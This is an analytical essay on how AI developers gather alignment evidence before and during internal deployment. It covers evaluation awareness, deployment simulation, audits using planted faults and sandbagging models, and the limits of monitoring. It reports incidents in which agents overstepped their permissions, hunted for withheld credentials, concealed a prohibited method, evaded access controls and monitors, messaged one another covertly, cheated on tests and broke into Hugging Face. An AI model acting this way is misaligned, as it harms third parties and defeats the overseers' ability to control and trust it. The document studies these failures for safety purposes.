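By August, Anthropic held that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replied that it could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. This objection is strong because the tests are supposed to detect models with something to hide, and those models have a reason to change their behaviour when they notice a test. Experiments on mostly aligned models, which have no particular reason to do so, will tend to find that awareness makes little difference. The suppression experiments help because suppressing awareness would affect both kinds of model, but only if researchers have found the right internal signals.

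Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In December 2026, OpenAI described a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", which means reasoning about the test or the people overseeing it. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This somewhat surprised the company, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows somebody is checking. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For instance, a hypothetical model that believes a test measures persistence may treat a warning as an obstacle to get past, but stop at the same warning in a customer's system.

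A model's awareness of being tested could therefore make the measured rate of misbehaviour too high or too low, depending on what the model takes the test to be about, so an evaluator can't correct for it by assuming that the true rate is always somewhat higher. The tests in OpenAI's study could still help to rank models, but they were much less useful for deciding whether the rate of ignored warnings was low enough to allow a particular use.

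Researchers disagree about how serious the situation has become. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about behaviour outside the settings tested. But he thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal.

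### Replaying real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it harder for a model to recognise. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method called deployment simulation, which Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues developed at OpenAI. They take an anonymised conversation with an earlier model, cut it off at a certain point, and have the new model write the next reply. They repeat this across many conversations and use the rate of each kind of misbehaviour to predict its rate after release. They can later check the prediction against real traffic.

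The team tried the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before they could see any data from real use. They analysed the other three models after the real results were known, so the evidence from those models is less convincing. The study covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, from banned content to deception. Where the rate of misbehaviour changed significantly between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Standard tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

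The comparison is a little unfair to standard tests, because researchers design many of them to provoke failures, not to predict how often they will occur. But companies do use such tests to judge whether a new model is safer than the last one, and on this evidence they shouldn't rely on them for that. The simulation also found that GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator and then told users it had run a web search, a failure nobody had been looking for. The researchers believe the method would have caught this before release.

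The main advantage seems to be that the model can't easily recognise the test. When the researchers asked a model whether it was being tested, it said yes for 98.9% to 100% of standard safety tests, but for only 5.4% of real conversations and a similarly low share of simulated ones. (These figures aren't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic measured whether the model was considering the possibility unprompted.) Metagaming appeared in up to 76% of standard tests but in only 0.12% of real conversations.

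Deployment simulation, in which a new model answers existing conversations, could provide alignment evidence considerably earlier. The conversations are already there when a developer saves the first usable snapshot of the model, and thousands of copies can answer them at once. The developer could therefore get a decent forecast of how a chatbot will behave before any employee or customer uses it. Outsiders could do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, although the predictions made with it were weaker.

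Tests built from old records are less helpful for AI research inside a laboratory, where a model may use tools hundreds of times in a single task to search through code and change files. Each tool response depends on what the new model has just done, so an old record isn't enough. OpenAI has another language model simulate the responses, using a snapshot of the code and recorded tool calls. An automated evaluator could barely tell the resulting sessions from real ones, but OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal to the model that it is being tested.

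Old conversations also don't contain the new work that people will give a more capable model. Mythos Preview's extra risk came largely from this kind of work. If employees trusted the previous model only with ten-minute jobs, a replay of their requests shows only how the new model handles jobs of that length. The week of coding requests that Anthropic replayed during its 24-hour review has the same limitation, because staff had written them for earlier, weaker models.

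The tests are also unlikely to catch very rare failures. The researchers mention risks that appear in only one out of tens of millions of conversations. If they had run all 1.3 million conversations through a single model, they would have had about a 12% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million. They can also count only the failures that their automated graders recognise.

A more direct way to make a test realistic is to give the model real tools and a real network, but then the test can do real damage. thezvi recounts an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI. A model that acts on other people's computers without anyone watching is already in high-stakes use, even if its developer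 calls it a test, so in this case the evidence did not arrive before the use.

### Auditing by AI agents

OpenAI has a set of fixed tests for known problems. For GPT-6.2 it checked, among other things, whether agents get around explicit denials, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Fixed tests are quick to repeat, so a developer can run them on every new snapshot. But they cover only failures that somebody has already thought of, and OpenAI is still extending its tests to longer interactions and realistic research work.

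To look for other failures, OpenAI has AI agents use a large amount of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents can change the task or its surroundings, see how the model responds, and adjust the next attempt. They can create situations that rarely come up in ordinary work or that would be too dangerous to allow in real use. They have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross the boundary of an isolated computer to recover lost data, and making up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI also uses these failures to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain the model.

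Automated auditing could fit much more searching into the short period before internal use, and it is probably the best option when tests have to finish in days. Its findings are also easier to act on than a score, since staff can read exactly what the model did. As with any adversarial search, how much a clean result reassures depends on the skill of the searcher. An auditor built from a model closely related to the one being tested may miss the same behaviours and faults that model would miss. Anthropic's automated auditor for Mythos Preview also could not convincingly imitate the long sessions in which the worst behaviour later appeared.

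Learning from the audits also takes time. When auditor agents expose a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, staff confirm the finding and then build a new test from it, which they can use to compare models and try out repairs. If building the test takes two weeks and employees already have the model, the test will be too late for that model's first day of use but ready before its successor's.

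## Experiments that check whether the tests would find a planted flaw

When an audit finds nothing, either the model is sound or the audit missed a fault. To learn how often audits miss faults, researchers train a model to have a hidden one, give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the investigators find it. Researchers call the altered model a model organism and the exercise an auditing game.

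### From human teams to automated auditors

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic established this kind of experiment in March 2025 with *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

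That is a good result, but it comes from four teams and a single fault, so we can infer little from it about the share of faults that such teams would find. The teams also can't repeat the game once they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic replaced them with AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times. A single agent solved the same game 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and the system pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may overstate the agent's ability.

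Another agent, which Anthropic built for its assessment of Claude 4, found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. One reader complained that the missed behaviours included deliberately poor research and code that passes software tests by cheating, which are among the more dangerous behaviours for a laboratory.

AuditBench covers more faults. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They used four combinations of training methods, which gave 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It worked within a fixed limit on text in each investigation, then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

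The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. How the researchers planted the fault mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

An average can also hide faults that an audit almost never finds. In one group of models, the agent recognised opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs when it used conversation alone, but in 15 of 16 with the best tools. Repeating the conversation-only audit would have helped much less than changing the tool. But in a real audit, nobody knows in advance which tool is needed to find the fault.

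In a newer method, a small add-on makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of altered versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, and trained the add-on on them. It also works on altered versions that were not used to train it. On AuditBench it scored 59%, against 53% for the next-best method in their comparison. The current AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the real lead may be only about one percentage point.

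The add-on can examine a new variant quickly, but it works only on models derived from the one it was trained on. A laboratory with a new base model would apparently have to build a new collection of altered versions, which would lengthen testing when time is already short. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the add-on to a replica of the 2025 model, it revealed 16 of 52 behaviours but never the objective behind them.

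### Games that include healthy models

Every AuditBench model has a flaw, and the agent's instructions tell it so. Someone investigating a real model doesn't know whether it has a flaw, and has to avoid reporting one that doesn't exist.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model with Anthropic's pre-release settings. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to reach a verdict and classified all five models correctly.

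The automated auditor would have done much worse alone. Its summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of transcripts in which even the benign models behaved erratically. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. So this audit depended on a skilled person's attention, which is hard to scale up when new models arrive every month.

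The saboteurs had not been trained to evade the audit, and some wrote openly about their aims in their reasoning. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that Anthropic would probably notice a model that made little effort to hide its sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues published the results on 28 January 2026, which was four months too late for the release of Sonnet 4.5, the model they used. The results came 27 days before the internal use of Mythos Preview, but they apply to that model only if the audit works equally well on a much more capable model.

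Investigators did badly against models designed to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three had harmless quirks meant to confuse the investigators. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one model correctly. They had wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging and had missed one of the two that were. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

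In the same experiment, however, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a task restored its full performance on that task. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement wasn't a reliable sign of sandbagging. A developer may therefore be able to remove sandbagging without knowing whether the model was doing it.

### How the detection rate changes a clean result

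Suppose, with an invented figure, that a new model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. Let *d* be the probability that the audit finds such a fault, and assume that it never accuses a healthy model. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has the fault is

0.10 × (1 − *d*) / (0.10 × (1 − *d*) + 0.90)

| Detection rate *d* | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
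|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | AuditBench, hardest models | 8.0% |
| 35.5% | AuditBench, conversation only | 6.7% |
| 58.0% | AuditBench, best tool | 4.5% |
| 90.9% | Needed for a 1% chance | 1.0% |
| 99.1% | Needed for a 0.1% chance | 0.1% |

At the AuditBench rates, a clean audit leaves between 45% and 80% of the original risk. This reduction is useful, but it would hardly persuade a sceptic whose initial risk estimate was much higher than 10%.

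A developer also has to establish the audit's detection rate. By the rule of three, the developer would need to plant about 33 different faults, and the audit would need to find them all, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 9.1% of faults. Showing that it misses fewer than 0.9% would take about 330. AuditBench has 14 different behaviours, which is too few for either. Finding three saboteurs out of three, as Bowman did, is consistent at the same confidence level with a true detection rate as low as 37%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Even this calculation favours the audit, because it treats the three saboteurs as a random sample of the faults that matter.

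*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) corrects for the failures an audit misses by dividing the number found by the probability of finding each one, so ten failures found at a detection rate of 50% imply about 20 in total. If the audit finds none, the corrected total is zero at any detection rate. The correction therefore can't show how much a clean result is worth, which is why the example above needs a starting probability. The paper also includes a toy model in which audits get worse as AI systems grow. Measured alignment can then stay roughly flat while true alignment falls towards zero, and a laboratory that measured its detection rate only once, on a small system, would miss the decline.

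### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The table is reliable only if audits find natural faults about as often as planted ones. Planted faults may be easier to find, because researchers usually add them in a short burst of extra training on a narrow topic, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training leaves readable traces inside the model. A fault that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might leave no such trace. Shenoy and colleagues tested something close to this by planting two behaviours in the starting model before they built their add-on. The share of responses in which the model reported the behaviours fell from 22–26% to 8–10%.

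Models with planted flaws may also reveal them in their written reasoning. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted race and gender biases in clinical models and had an agent look for them. When the agent could only converse with the models, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often they mentioned the bias in their reasoning. An audit that relies on such remarks may fail on a model that doesn't make them.

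On the other side, Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbaggers may have been harder to catch than accidental ones, since one team had trained them specifically to fool the other. A natural sandbagger might have to reason about its strategy in writing, where a monitor could read it. Some planted faults are also barely there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour when prompted to. An auditor who misses a fault that hardly ever appears has not failed very badly. (The larger models behind AuditBench's main results all showed their behaviours more strongly than the unaltered model did.)

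These biases don't obviously cancel, and nobody knows how large they are. Researchers can also plant only the faults they think of, so planted faults are not a sample of the unforeseen ones that worry Yudkowsky.

The models are also behind the frontier. AuditBench's main results come from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model Meta released in 2024. An auditor stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 might find more of its planted flaws, but a more capable target might also be better at hiding them. One author at Redwood Research was unsure whether current assessment techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

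The experiments therefore give stronger grounds for doubting a clean audit than for trusting one. If auditors miss planted faults in older models, even when they know a fault exists and have ten guesses, a developer needs a specific reason to expect better on the new model. Finding every planted fault is evidence only about faults of those kinds.

### Whether automated researchers could shorten the work

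After finding a fault, the developer still has to repair it and test again. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers holds back progress in alignment. If so, AI agents could save much time.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a small open model, and used its score to choose what to try next. They worked for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance.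 Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

The agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their best methods also improved results on an unseen test and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents had learned more than how to pass particular tests.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and passed it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed. The agents could revise theirs repeatedly, and their final score was the best of roughly 150, which biases it upwards. Five agents also worked during those 6.4 hours, for a total of 32 agent-hours.

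Some of the published differences between agents and human researchers look larger than they are. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the humans were easy to beat there. Chen and colleagues use the result to argue for dividing the labour, with people choosing the tests and refining the methods that agents find.

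The experiment most relevant to a laboratory used Sonnet 5, a weaker Claude model, to repair an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%. At about 60 hours per round, a developer could fit several rounds of such repair into Anthropic's 14-day wait.

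That could shorten the time it takes to gather evidence about failures that somebody can already measure, but it does little for other failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no test, and that some failures may appear only during days of continuous work, so each attempt takes days to judge. The paper's current title makes a weaker claim than that of the first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

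Repairing a model can also make the test less reliable. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, the agent trained the model to do better on the same kind of automated audit that then supplied its score. A higher score could mean that the fault was gone, or that the audit had become worse at finding it. In AuditBench, models trained not to confess their planted behaviours confessed less but still had them, which shows that the second is possible. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

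A developer can guard against this by keeping some audits out of the repair loop and later testing whether they find newly planted faults. The 60 hours do not include time for this testing.

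## What monitored internal use has revealed

Real work exposes faults that nobody thought to plant, because employees give a model long, messy jobs on computers where its mistakes have consequences. This evidence always arrives after internal use has begun, but it may still arrive before release, or before the developer trusts the model with more sensitive work.

### Incidents with Mythos Preview

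Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while its staff used Claude Mythos Preview. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it put internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Some versions searched for passwords and other credentials that staff had deliberately kept from them.

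More rarely, the model tried to hide what it had done. In one case, it got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then worked out an answer of its own, reasoning that this one shouldn't be too accurate. When researchers examined the model's activations during such episodes, they found signals associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

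Nearly all the incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic is fairly confident that these versions were trying to finish the user's task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. Its monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, but the experiments with planted faults showed that the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the monitoring was to detect such deception.

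Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally. It had some clues because the model had cheated in loosely similar ways during training. But it was unclear how this would carry over to real work, and the 24-hour review had not resolved the question. Anthropic calls this kind of surprise "a concerning precedent".

The company blames the model's greater ability, not worse alignment. It compares Mythos Preview to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and ordinary users often find its methods harder to follow. It is also reliable enough that people check it less closely. This makes internal work harder to use as evidence, because people watch the model less carefully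 as the damage it could do grows.

Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response, and it considers the final version greatly improved but not completely free of the tendency. The evidence therefore arrived in time for the limited release on 7 April. Based on it, Anthropic urged its partners not to deploy the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

This evidence came too late for the earliest internal use, which put more at risk than a few lost evaluation jobs. Staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement. Anthropic concedes that the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions in the six pathways to harm that the company considered. Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought these errors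 posed no significant danger with this model, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

The final version's better record must cover less than 42 days, because the first version entered widespread use 42 days before the system card came out. A small pilot with outside partners, some of whom had earlier versions, produced no reports of serious alignment incidents, so Anthropic would have missed the problem if it had relied on the pilot.

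### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had at one point withdrawn its own staff's access to the same model.

Earlier models tended to give up when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying. In one job, it worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the benchmark's rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access, then followed the benchmark's rules and posted on GitHub. In another job, it tried to get other systems'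 private solutions, and when an automated check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing. It was quite open about this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not covered such failures. Many of its safeguards checked one action at a time, but a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training this model to remember them better helped it stay aligned for longer. A new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it until the user reviews what happened.

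To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on the machine it was using. The low rating is defensible, since the damage would have been limited, but the command did no harm because it timed out, not because of the safeguards. The replay was a rough comparison, because the model may not have attempted the same thing the second time. OpenAI then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

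This is probably the best example of monitored use working as intended, but outsiders heard about it late. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. The incident therefore happened no later than about 11 May, apparently before OpenAI celebrated the model's mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour. In the meantime, other companies building long-running agents could not learn from the failure. The law put little pressure on OpenAI to disclose it sooner. California's SB 53, the only state AI safety law then in force, lets the largest developers report internal risks privately, once a quarter or on another reasonable schedule.

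The dates also allow a rough estimate of how long a repair takes. If "several weeks" means four, at least six weeks passed between the GitHub incident and the return of access. That is three times Anthropic's 14-day wait before capability research, so a developer that found a similar problem on the first day of such a wait would probably still be fixing it when the wait ended.

### The Hugging Face incident

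In July 2026, while taking a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its customers get, to find out what its models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found unauthorised ways to communicate with one another and to get online, then looked for answers on other companies' systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and a smaller part came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

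Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the 27 June alert.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
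| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity disables an internal service |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents are messaging and reaching the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI begins stopping the tests and connects its agents to the intrusion |
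| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Some of these were credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so the intrusion had reached one of the systems OpenAI relies on for evidence.

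#### Early signs that did not stop the test

OpenAI had relevant evidence before the break-in. Its staff first noticed the messages about six weeks earlier, and the alert came two weeks earlier. But the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July were not the people who had seen the early signs, and these leaders did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Evidence has to reach someone who understands it and can stop the work. OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

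OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may slightly overstate the monitor's ability, because the company used hindsight from the investigation to improve its detection of this type of behaviour. Even so, a day's warning would probably have been enough for somebody to stop the test.

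#### When the test is the high-stakes use

Like the Anthropic evaluation in which models hacked real websites, this test was itself a high-stakes use. Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing before deployment, Axios reports. If testing starts on the day of the first usable snapshot, *g* is zero and

lead time = 0 − *t* = −*t*

A faster test makes this number less negative, but no test can make it positive. Before the test starts, the developer needs other evidence that the test environment will contain the model. But whether it will depends on how good the model is at finding software flaws, which is what the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand, and the agents still got out through flaws that nobody had known about.

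Alignment evidence may be needed even before the first usable snapshot exists. The first message between agents was sent during a training run, two months before the break-in, and OpenAI found that some of the dangerous habits, which training sometimes rewarded, became more common as training went on.

The test's design made the incident worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Agents rarely gave up on them, and some tried increasingly risky approaches. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. A test that accepts answers obtained by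 cheating is also a poor measure of ability, so OpenAI took the risk and got weaker evidence than it had wanted.

The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. Others read the messages and refused to take part. The 1,200 agents were therefore not independent trials, which the rule of three requires. A long record of single agents behaving well might be very weak evidence of what happens when one of them finds a way out and tells the rest.

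### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. The developer gives a new model to a few people and watches it closely. If something goes wrong, the developer pauses or withdraws the model, then repairs it and the safeguards before widening access. The aim is to find the failures that tests miss while the harm is still small. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and experience with Mythos Preview and the long-running model supports this.

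The approach also improves later tests. OpenAI found that models that did better on tests built from real incidents went on to behave more safely in actual use. The company also stopped using a model that its staff valued. An employee who posts as Roon, quoted by Transformer, thought it was a good sign for safety that OpenAI took down "a well loved system" at the expense of its own progress.

Monitored internal use has revealed some problems before they caused harm. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* describes an event that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that training meant to help models resist malicious instructions caused the behaviour.

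A defender of iterative deployment can fairly say that the Hugging Face incident doesn't count against the method, because OpenAI wasn't following it. More than a thousand agents were running with reduced safeguards and without the monitors OpenAI used elsewhere. Anthropic only partly followed the method with Mythos Preview, since it went from a small testing group to widespread internal use after a single day. Only the deployment of the long-running model followed it fairly closely.

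This defence supports the method but does not excuse the companies that claim to follow it. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. While it was monitoring one model carefully, it had lost track of another. A developer that relies on iterative deployment has to apply it to every use of every capable model, including tests and training runs that staff may not consider deployment.

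### Failures that nobody sees or can undo

Iterative deployment works only if people can see the failures and recover from them. So far they mostly have. Anthropic says its monitoring detected attempts by Mythos Preview to get around restrictions, and that none of them was subtle. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because monitoring would be least likely to detect subtle attempts.

Sabotage of research would be harder to detect than a break-in. Transformer suggests that a model could alter a few numbers, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards false leads. Nobody knows the right answer to a research question in advance, so a sabotaged result may look like an ordinary failure. A model might also behave well for months to avoid detection. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for earlier models, but it gave their clean records less weight when it assessed Mythos Preview,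 because the jump in ability was larger than usual. If models keep improving at that rate, the same clean record will be weaker evidence about each new model.

Some work also escapes monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reported in October 2026 that, by METR's estimate, only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the review looked at the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system. Coverage may be better now, but outsiders learned about the July gaps three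 months later.

With coverage of 75% to 94%, monitors would miss 6% to 25% of failures if failures were spread evenly and the monitors caught every one they had access to. The Hugging Face incident suggests failures may not be spread evenly. The tests that led to it had weaker safeguards and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning, so the most dangerous activity was also among the least monitored.

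Monitoring can record a failure without explaining it. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may prove trivial, but someone has to examine them first, and the models may stay in use in the meantime. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

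The public sees less than the companies do. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing. Inc. Russia reports that the case refers to at least 80 incidents, and that the state says OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions by its agents, though most of these intrusions had never become public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. If the state is right about the number, people outside the company were judging iterative deployment on a small part of its record.

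Even a visible failure may be impossible to undo. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result that its long-running model had posted on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it. Several later record-setting entries used the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. That leak did little damage and may have helped the field, but nobody could have retrieved something more dangerous either. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The owners can delete the dataset, but not any copies that people made.

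Future failures may be much larger. In his September essay, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar behaviour and greater ability could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The events of July do not show that this forecast is right, but one of the people who investigated the attack shares his sense of urgency. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the investigator calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

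Monitored use is still worthwhile, because a developer that skipped it would discover the same failures later, when more people depended on the model. But it should not be the first serious evidence about hidden or permanent failures, because the developer may discover those only after they have done damage, or never.

A developer can try to keep failures recoverable by limiting what the model can do. For example, it can back up data before the model touches it, withhold passwords, or have a person approve anything that leaves the company. These limits make the model slower and less useful, so staff stop applying them once they trust it. A month of good behaviour under tight restrictions is evidence only of how the model behaves under those restrictions, so the developer has to start monitoring afresh when it removes them.

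## Outside assessments and written risk reports

Most public information about monitored use comes from the companies that did the monitoring. An outside evaluator has less reason to play down bad news, so its judgement is more likely to persuade people on both sides. But it usually starts later than the company's own staff and has to negotiate for access.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited step-by-step reasoning. It also shared private information about how it used and monitored its agents and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which private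 facts could be made public, and published the joint report on 19 May.

The report assesses companies rather than single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a release was imminent. This makes it useful for gathering evidence about internal use, because it also covers models that customers never see.

METR wanted to know whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards).

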